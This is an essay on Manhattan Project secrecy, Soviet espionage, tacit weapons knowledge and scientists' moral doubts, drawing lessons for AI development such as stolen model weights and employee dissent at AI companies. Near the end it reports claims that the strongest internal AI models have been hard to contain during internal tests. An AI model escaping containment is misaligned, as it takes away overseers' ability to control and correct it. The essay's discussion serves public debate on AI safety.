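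About half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project at one time or another, and agents found roughly one leak for every 330 of them. That is not a bad record, but it excludes the leaks that agents missed, which included the worst ones.

Soviet intelligence had informants in both the British and American programmes. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the British report that had found a bomb feasible. Moscow had it about as early as American scientists did, because the chairman of the American uranium committee had filed his copy away without showing it to them. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, each handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the material at 10,000 typed pages.

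Soviet recruiters seldom offered the physicists money, because appeals to "the good of the world" worked better. The Soviet Union was then an ally against Hitler. Some spies therefore had moral reasons for breaking the secrecy, as Szilard had for advocating it.

Censorship itself also revealed information. Soviet physicists noticed that well-known scientists had stopped publishing in American journals, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. Censoring the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, had a similar effect. The government released the report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it because he expected scientists to go home and talk. He wanted to publish what he could not keep secret and prosecute anyone who revealed the rest. After the first printing, the censors removed a sentence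 about a problem that can shut down a reactor. Soviet readers compared the first two printings line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

By bombing Hiroshima, the United States had already disclosed the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb works. Ord compares a government deciding whether to fund a bomb to a bidder in an auction where everyone pays but only a high enough bid wins anything. The government might spend a fortune and get nothing, so it is sensible to be cautious. Hiroshima removed that risk for other governments, and Stalin enlarged his programme at once.

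Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, told President Truman in September 1945 that the remaining secrets were mainly details of the bomb's construction and manufacture. He added that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Ord reports a common estimate that spying brought the Soviet test forward by one to two years. The American historian Richard Rhodes favours two years, mainly because Moscow learned about plutonium from its spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait for the Smyth Report.

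That reasoning probably overstates the gain. Between those dates the Soviet programme was tiny, with about twenty scientists and thirty support staff in 1943, and could make little use of the information it had. Uranium was also scarce. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's head, thought that ore captured in Germany had advanced his first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. While uranium supply limited progress, a better blueprint could not have produced a bomb much sooner. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work and had his colleagues' reputation to protect, said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experiments his team had to do.

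Fuchs may also have helped by giving Soviet scientists confidence that a design would work. A Los Alamos veteran, writing for the Hoover Institution, argued that they faced heavy punishment for failure and could take risks only when they had reason to expect success. A description of a bomb that had already worked gave them that reason. The lower end of the range looks more likely, though nobody can test how the Soviet program would have gone without the spies.

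Ord draws a lesson for any developer who plans to build powerful AI first and work out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. He estimates that even with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety work, so safety work has to proceed alongside the development of the AI itself.

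Ord concedes that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that it had an unusual supply of sympathisers to recruit. A rival who steals ideas may also remain a long way behind, since the Soviet Union had most of the important ideas by the end of 1945 and still needed nearly four years to test a bomb. Ord's advice is sounder where a thief can take the finished product.

### "Born secret"

Congress gave nuclear secrecy a permanent legal basis with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called restricted data, which covers information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, no matter who produces it. Unlike most government secrets, this information is "born secret", meaning that no official has to classify it. On a literal reading, a citizen who works out such information from library books has created a state secret.

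The government tried to enforce this in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin. The magazine planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out without access to classified documents, and he wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. In March a federal judge forbade publication, which American courts almost never do. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

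In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) describes how the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to Morland's article and in effect confirmed some of his guesses, as the deletion from the Smyth Report had done for Soviet readers. It also made collecting such information a libertarian cause. A student helping the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

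### Skill that nobody wrote down

Few states have the bomb, even though the written knowledge was hard to contain. Scarce fissile material explains much of this. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) offers a second explanation, that designing the weapons also depends on tacit knowledge, which is not written down.

MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, symbols or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which people pass on by practice and personal contact. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach a child to do it. Documents can preserve explicit knowledge indefinitely, but a skill is lost if nobody practises it or learns it from those who did. They argued that if weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the surviving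 documents would not be enough, and people would have to reinvent the bomb. In that qualified sense, the world would have "uninvented" it. Anders, by contrast, had thought that the surviving blueprints would make the danger permanent.

In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, because turning known physics into a working bomb raised engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

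MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. The designers said that their computer models were only approximations and that they used judgement to decide when to trust them. A new recruit took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One man had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and given up. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

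The third body of evidence is the record of other countries. MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the five earliest programmes are as follows.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help from veterans of an earlier programme | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
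| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

None of the later programmes was quicker than the first, as they should have been if documents were enough to build a bomb. An official was surprised when Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the Soviet design centre, which ended up needing many times that number. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but British planners still badly underestimated the work. They foresaw a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together, and by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The British also found that they could not simply duplicate the American bomb, and they changed its design twice.

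Later cases also suggest that designs and equipment are not enough without expertise. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan's engineers still took several years to master part of it. One official remarked that a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought advanced machinery and relevant software from abroad, but had no bomb when war interrupted its programme in 1991. International inspectors found that the programme lacked skilled people, though an Israeli air raid on Iraq's reactor in 1981 had also set it back.

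The number of years each country took is weaker evidence than it looks, because skill was not the only cause of delay. All of them except the United States had fewer resources, and each had to produce its own fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this, and also that the first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had full access to Los Alamos's documents, but deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos in its early tests. The first three, in 1953 and 1954, were failures or disappointments, but they therefore prove little about how hard copying is. Some of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also had a motive to stress the importance of experience, because they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. Their testimony is more credible because colleagues who favoured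 a ban agreed with them about tacit knowledge.

Relearning how to build nuclear weapons would probably be easier than inventing them was, because everyone would know that it is possible. Some of the relevant skills would survive in the nuclear power industry, and others in ordinary military and industrial work. A government in a hurry might also accept a crude weapon. The argument for uninvention is therefore best understood as a claim that, in a disarmed world, a state would need longer to rebuild the bomb and inspectors would have longer to catch it. Christopher Ford, an American arms control official, reached a similar view of states that might give up their weapons and hope to rebuild them in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes his warning that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence, even if, as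 the writer Jonathan Schell held, nobody can erase the knowledge.

The end of American nuclear testing in 1992 provided a partial test of this argument. At a meeting in 1993, several Los Alamos veterans feared that younger colleagues would certify new weapons with little or no data. The laboratories turned to computer simulation and to experiments without a nuclear explosion. The sociologists Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke later revised the uninvention argument to account for this change. They described a process of repair, in which the laboratories lost the old basis for their credibility as experts and rebuilt it on a new one. On their account, knowledge is not simply lost when a practice ends, because institutions with money and a mission will work to replace it. A government that wanted the skill to disappear would therefore have to stop funding that work.

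Nick Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, looks beyond designers to the whole nuclear weapons complex, which he treats as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. Losing tacit knowledge is only part of what he calls "unmaking" it. Governments would also have to dismantle the organisations, set up new forms of control, and persuade people to see the weapons differently. This is more realistic than waiting for experts to die, but it requires most of the political change that disarmament needed in the first place. A state that no longer valued the weapons would be unlikely to rebuild them even if it remembered how.

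### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Livermore. In 1964 only four or five countries had the bomb, and the laboratory wanted to know how easily the next, or "Nth", country could design its own. It recruited three young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, because they knew nothing about weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes the aim from declassified papers. Using only unclassified information, the recruits were to "produce a credible weapon design" that would give a small nation real influence abroad.

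The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment at the Livermore laboratory had no fissile material and built nothing. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons specialists sent back the probable result. By 1967 they had a paper design for a bomb that the laboratory's experts thought would very likely have worked.

This is strong evidence that secrecy about the general principles no longer protected anyone by the mid-1960s, because competent physicists with a good library could work them out in less than three years. The result is weaker evidence that a small country could have built the bomb. The three men did not have to make parts or handle dangerous metals, and the specialists' replies spared them the trial and error through which, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, people acquire tacit knowledge. They also had American training, nearly twenty years of public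 discussion to draw on, and the certainty that a solution existed.

Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, moved partway between the two positions. In the 1970s he argued publicly that a small group with stolen fissile material could make a crude weapon with ordinary equipment, though no one is known to have tried. In an analysis he later co-wrote, he still considered this possible but put more emphasis on the range of experienced specialists the group would need.

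### Model weights

In the 1990s, MacKenzie described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to artificial intelligence, since programmers could not write rules for skills that nobody could state. Developers have since got round this by training models on examples. The resulting weights contain abilities that no one has written down as rules. A thief can copy those weights, whereas a spy could not steal the skills that bomb designers were unable to put into words.

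A group that stole an AI model could use and adapt it but might struggle to train a successor, even without controls on chips. Engineers have to choose and clean the data, judge which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale, and notice when an expensive training run is going wrong. They learn much of this on the job and take that knowledge with them when they change employers. The need for these skills will become less of a barrier as AI models take over more of the work of building AI.

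The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how quickly AI abilities now become available to everyone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

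The two figures are compatible. Raschka used overall scores from a range of tests, while Epoch looked at a single demanding field seven weeks earlier. A model can score close to the leaders on average and still be well behind them in one kind of work, and one new release can change either figure by months. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the true frontier is larger.

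These months and the four years of the Soviet bomb measure different things, so they do not show that AI secrets leak sixteen times as fast. The Soviet figure is the time a country took to reach a single threshold, starting with almost no industry for the purpose, while the AI figures are the gaps between developers who are all well under way. Ord's dates for the hydrogen bomb allow a closer comparison, because the Soviet Union had an established programme by then. The Americans tested one in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953, or in 1955 if one counts only a bomb that drew most of its power from fusion, so the lag was one to three years. The developers of open-weight models mostly train their own from published research and experience, so a short lag does not necessarily mean that anyone has stolen anything.

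Nuclear weapons and AI differ more in what happens when the lag ends than in how long it lasts. After the Soviet test, one more government had the bomb. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, everyone with enough computing power can get the model that same day, and the developer cannot take it back.

### A secret in December 2026

Two AI companies now face a version of Szilard's choice. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American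 standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026).

The companies have a large advantage over Szilard because organisations can replace a weak cipher, whereas nobody could make uranium impossible to split. The method therefore has to stay secret only until enough organisations have switched, and silence about it can be justified as a way to gain that time. The two discoverers have also agreed with each other, unlike the physicists in New York and Paris, and governments are already involved.

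Their statement does reveal that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them, much as Hiroshima showed other governments that a bomb was worth paying for. Silence would have concealed this, but it would also have given banks and network operators no reason to hurry. Outsiders must rely on the companies and a few officials to judge how serious the danger is. Two laboratories made the discovery separately, as happened at Columbia and in Paris in 1939, so others may make it too. If a third laboratory finds the weaknesses before the switch is complete, keeping them secret will require its cooperation, as secrecy once required Joliot's.

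## Why did scientists who had doubts go on building the bombs?

Szilard feared a German bomb and tried to keep fission research quiet to prevent one. The same fear led many physicists to build a bomb for the Allies. Even Frisch and Peierls, who warned in 1940 that the weapon would kill many civilians, saw a case for building it. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) quotes their reasoning that no shelter would protect people against a German bomb, so the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one.

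Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, reasoned in the same way. He wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. "My scenario never envisaged that we should use it," he wrote in 1985 (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*).

Byers, in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002), found no sign that the men in charge of the project ever systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. In May 1943 the committee that ran the project was already discussing a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 Groves agreed with a War Department official that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead".

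In November 1944 an American scientific intelligence mission code-named Alsos captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. Rotblat learned by the end of the year that the Germans had given up, but some scientists in Chicago wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" until the last day of the European war. Fear of a German bomb explains why those who had not heard the news stayed until Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but it does not explain why work went faster than ever in the ten weeks between the surrender and the first test.

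### Rotblat's departure

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that his side was betraying an ally. When he heard that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to go home.

The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe on a private matter, but he easily showed that the rest was made up. The officer admitted that the file was worthless, yet still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues were to be told that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. According to Holdren's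 *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide.

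He wrote this forty years later, based on conversations with people he happened to know. Other testimony supports what he said about curiosity. Teller told Szilard in July 1945 that he had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me". The physicist Richard Feynman admitted near the end of his life that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, called a meeting about the bomb's effect on civilisation. Oppenheimer persuaded those who came that the world had to learn of the weapon before the war ended, or the new United Nations would begin without knowing about it. Wilson later said in a documentary film that he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany fell. He said that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he knew of nobody who had left. Rotblat had left less than five months before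 Germany's defeat, but the security officers had hidden his reason.

In his biography *Oppenheimer: The Tragic Intellect* (2006), the sociologist and historian Charles Thorpe stresses how much the laboratory's moral life depended on its director. People trusted Oppenheimer's depth and assumed he was dealing with the hard questions, while he told them those questions belonged to Washington. Both he and they could therefore regard the questions as someone else's responsibility.

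### What the Chicago scientists asked for

Organised doubt arose at the University of Chicago, where the project's Metallurgical Laboratory had finished most of its main tasks and people had time to talk. Alice Kimball Smith, a historian who had lived at Los Alamos during the war, traced the scientists' movement to Chicago in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965). The army ordered the younger staff to meet only in twos and threes, but they held seminars anyway. The lighter workload may not fully explain their scruples, since Chicago also had Szilard and James Franck, refugees with long experience of governments going wrong. Franck had joined in 1942 on the condition that, if America was the first to have a bomb, he could put his views on its use to someone at the highest level.

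He used that right in June 1945. Franck, Hughes and colleagues, in *The Franck Report* (1945), a paper by seven scientists including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, advised against an unannounced attack on Japan. Their argument covered two cases:

1. If states could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack would destroy the trust on which such an agreement depends. The United States should first show the bomb to the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.
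2. If no agreement was likely, an arms race would begin the morning after the first explosion. The United States should then put off even a demonstration and use the time to increase its lead.

Franck and his colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb after four. They never proposed stopping work on the bomb. In the second case they considered, the work would have continued, with more money if possible. Most of the scientists who had doubts questioned only whether to use the weapon, which largely explains why they went on building it.

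Their advice probably came too late, because the Interim Committee, a small group that advised the president on atomic energy, had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago work, forwarded the paper with a covering note that Byers reads as an attempt to weaken its effect. Four days later a panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Military censors inked out some of the paper's sentences, even in the archived copy.

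Szilard then appealed to President Truman. His first draft, dated 3 July and quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all "in the present phase of the war". The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked him not to use the bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others signed it on 17 July, among them the physicist Eugene Wigner and many junior chemists and research assistants. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed.

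Truman nearly met the milder condition without seeing the petition. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them. The Allies did not mention the bomb or say whether the emperor could stay, so Szilard could fairly have argued that the terms were not detailed enough.

Compton had meanwhile asked for a poll. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945), Daniels reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

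| Proposed course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Public demonstration only, with no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

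Both sides could cite this result in their favor. About 83 percent wanted some kind of demonstration first, but 87 percent chose an option that allowed eventual full use of the bomb. The most popular option was also the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty bay or a naval base full of people.

Groves deliberately delayed Szilard's petition. According to Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it went through Compton and an army colonel to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, then filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to. Two official lists sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who took many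 of the signers' job titles from these lists when he published the petition, infers that officials used them for retaliation.

### "Technically sweet" and "known sin"

Writers often quote two remarks by Oppenheimer to explain why the physicists went on. He made the first in April 1954, at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. The board asked why he had advised against an urgent hydrogen bomb programme in 1949 and later stopped objecting. Oppenheimer answered that the early design made little technical sense, but the 1951 design by Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. When people see something technically sweet, he said, they do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making.

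Oppenheimer was defending his loyalty, so he had a motive to describe his change of mind as purely technical. Still, his account of the atomic bomb matches what Rotblat heard from colleagues. In that account, scientists put off arguing about what to do with the weapon until they had built it, and by then it would belong to the government.

In a lecture in November 1947, J. Robert Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin" and could not lose that knowledge. Some colleagues resented the confession. The mathematician John von Neumann joked that people sometimes confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Late in life, Oppenheimer explained that he had meant the sin of pride, because the physicists had thought they knew what was good for mankind. He had not meant that they should have refused to build the bomb.

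### Would someone else have built it?

James Chadwick, the British physicist who discovered the neutron, realised in spring 1941 that some country was bound to make a bomb. He began taking sleeping pills and was still taking them 28 years later. Tallarita remarks that if a weapon is truly inevitable, it is pointless to ask whether anyone should build it.

The argument that a rival would build the bomb anyway holds only if the rival would have built one at about the same time. In 1942 nobody in Britain or America could rule out a German bomb, so the decision to build looks reasonable even though the fear proved mistaken. After the end of 1944 the only plausible rival was the Soviet Union, which had a tiny programme. The American bomb was part of the reason the Soviets greatly enlarged that programme after Hiroshima, and this expansion later seemed to justify the American bomb.

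In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later and probably to several countries at once. Nobody can say whether that would have been safer. Barak believes that whatever can be built will be built, but that people can still choose how to use it.

Expecting a rival to build the bomb may justify having one as a deterrent, which was all Rotblat wanted, but not dropping two on a country that could not have made its own. In *Designed to Kill* (2012), the philosopher John Forge argues that a weapon's design outlasts the war it was made for, so scientists who arm a just cause also arm governments and causes they cannot foresee. A scientist who accepted this might still have joined in 1942, but could not have told himself that the work would be used only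 against Hitler.

### Who should decide how to use it?

When Szilard asked Teller to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, Teller refused. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he wrote that the "accident" of having worked out the weapon should not give scientists a voice in its use. He thought the decision belonged to the people as a whole, and that the only cause scientists should take up was lifting the secrecy so that people would have the facts. He suggested that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince everyone that the next war would be fatal.

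Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, defended a similar division of labour in 1947. He argued that a scientist who had to make sure nobody misused his discoveries would have no time to make any, so society should take responsibility for their uses. But he had acted differently in 1939, when he closed his laboratory to visitors from totalitarian states so that those states would not benefit from his work.

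Teller and Bridgman were right that knowing physics does not give anyone the authority to govern. But in July 1945 citizens could not decide about the bomb, because they did not know it existed. Teller's plan would have informed them by using the bomb, and by then the most important decision would already have been made. He also misjudged Szilard's petition, which advised Truman but expressly left the decision to him.

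The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists, like everyone else, must weigh the harm they can foresee. They could leave this duty to others only if those others knew enough to carry it out. Because of wartime secrecy, almost nobody outside the project knew enough, so the duty stayed with the scientists. Douglas's argument is a better reply to Bridgman than asking scientists to control every use of their work, because it requires only that they think about likely harms and tell someone who can act.

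Public control might not have produced the restraint that Franck's committee hoped for. The committee thought it far from certain that properly informed Americans would support using the bomb, and it pointed to public opposition to poison gas. But in a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 percent approved of the bombings. Respondents answered amid news of victory and knew little about radiation, so we can't infer from the poll what an informed public would have said beforehand.

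Teller soon entered politics as the leading scientific advocate of the hydrogen bomb. In later life he sometimes claimed that he had opposed the attack on Hiroshima. In *Martian perspectives* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein contrasts that claim with the letter. Teller also told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists should not apply political pressure. By then, Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice to use the bomb.

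### Refusing alone, or staying to persuade

As far as anyone knows, Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb. By late 1944 no physicist at Los Alamos was indispensable. Scientists who stayed because they thought one resignation would change nothing were probably right that it would not have slowed the work.

When hundreds of people repeat the same reasoning, they help to bring about the result that each takes for granted. One refusal can lead to others only if people hear about it, so the order to keep quiet mattered as much as the resignation. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, refused an invitation to join the British team, but she was in Sweden and few people knew of her decision. In 1942, when very few people understood chain reactions, a handful of leading physicists could have slowed the work badly by refusing. A person can also refuse in order to avoid taking part in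 something wrong. Teller accepted this, and told Szilard that he would stop work if he became convinced that it was immoral.

Others stayed because they hoped to influence the decision from inside. The physicists with the most access to power, the members of the panel, recommended an attack. In 1944 Niels Bohr proposed to Roosevelt and Churchill that they tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea. Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, urged on 27 June 1945 that Japan be given a warning, but he did not change the decision. Insiders who agreed with the policy appeared influential because the decision went their way.

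The scientists had more success once they could speak in public. Chicago scientists and their colleagues lobbied Congress and helped win the 1946 law that moved atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission, according to Portside. Politicians listened because the scientists had inside knowledge, so staying on the project had been of some use to them. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine they founded, printed the Franck committee's paper in May 1946, after the United States had dropped the bombs. The paper became the founding document of nuclear arms control, according to the Bulletin's *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016).

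### Doubts inside AI companies

Recent writers have drawn opposite lessons about AI from these events. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, recalls that the physicists felt powerless to set limits on what they had made. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) argues that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and a matching responsibility. Both are partly right, because the physicists had real power over whether the work went ahead, especially early on, but very little over what the government did with the result.

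Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, according to more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Mills's sources are anonymous and the companies employ thousands, so outsiders can't tell how widespread the doubts are.

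These doubts go further than most of those in Chicago. A physicist could build a bomb and argue for leaving it in a bunker, where it would harm nobody. Mills's sources say that the strongest models have been hard to contain even in internal tests, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If so, developers cannot follow Oppenheimer in finishing the work and then arguing about it, because some of the danger would come before that argument.

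AI staff are freer to speak than the physicists were. Franck's committee wrote under a printed warning about the Espionage Act, whereas an AI researcher who breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks being sued or losing a career rather than going to prison. In 2024, after a public outcry, OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise it. Mills's sources still wanted anonymity, which suggests that speaking out remains risky.

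AI researchers can also change employers, which the physicists could hardly do because the government ran the only project. At least two of those who signed Szilard's petition were soldiers, who could not resign. But a researcher who moves takes valuable skills to a competitor. Philbrick (2026) describes the case of Jacob Coxon, who left OpenAI for Anthropic because he thought Anthropic took safety more seriously. The move may have signalled his concerns to OpenAI, but he went on training new models. He quit in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

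Collective refusal has changed a company's conduct at least once, though it didn't stop the technology. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018 and, according to Scientific American, got the company to drop a military drone project. But other contractors took over the work, and in 2025 Google abandoned its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

AI staff have the most power while their skills are scarce, and that power will shrink as models do more of the research. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. No group of Manhattan Project scientists ever forced a decision on their superiors like that. But the OpenAI employees used their power to restore a chief executive, and set no conditions about safety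 of the kind Franck set when he joined the project in 1942.

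## Why did the first plans for international control fail?

Franck's committee opposed a surprise attack on Japan partly to preserve the chance of international control, the 1940s term for placing atomic energy under an international authority. Niels Bohr had begun working for such control a year earlier, and he appealed directly to Roosevelt and Churchill, the two leaders who could offer it.

### Bohr, Bush and Conant

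Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. According to a recollection in The New York Review of Books, he had close friends among Soviet physicists and felt certain that the wartime alliance would not outlast the war as things stood. He expected an arms race and already knew that hydrogen bombs might make it worse. In an open letter to the United Nations, reprinted by the Nuclear Museum, Bohr later explained that he had wanted the allies to consult one another early because the danger threatened them all and discussing it might create the trust they would need on other matters. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that he did not specify how control would work.

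Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. On 18 September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to reject the suggestion of telling the world about "tube alloys", the code name for the bomb project. They also wanted enquiries made about Bohr. The Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) describes their agreement as an attempt to keep nuclear weapons in American and British hands.

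Rejecting Bohr's proposal kept little from the Soviet Union, which already had spies in the bomb project. Stalin would mainly have learned from an early approach that his allies were willing to talk. The proposal was therefore less reckless than Churchill thought, though nobody knows what Stalin would have offered in return.

Vannevar Bush was alarmed to learn that Roosevelt had discussed postwar atomic policy with Churchill without consulting his American advisers. He complained to Stimson on 25 September, according to his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944). Five days later he and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote to Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They proposed sharing the science with everyone, keeping only military and manufacturing details secret, and having an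 international organisation carry out inspections.

In November 1945 Bush turned this into a plan with stages. States would first share basic science, then gradually admit inspectors, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a version of the plan after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. In Moscow that December, the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes a bargain in which the Americans secured a promise that the commission would proceed by stages, and the Soviets secured its close tie to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The two governments spent the next three years arguing over the stages and the veto.

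### Why inspection was not enough

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee on American policy, chaired by his under secretary, Dean Acheson. Its consultants, headed by the public official David Lilienthal, wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, with Oppenheimer as their leading physicist.

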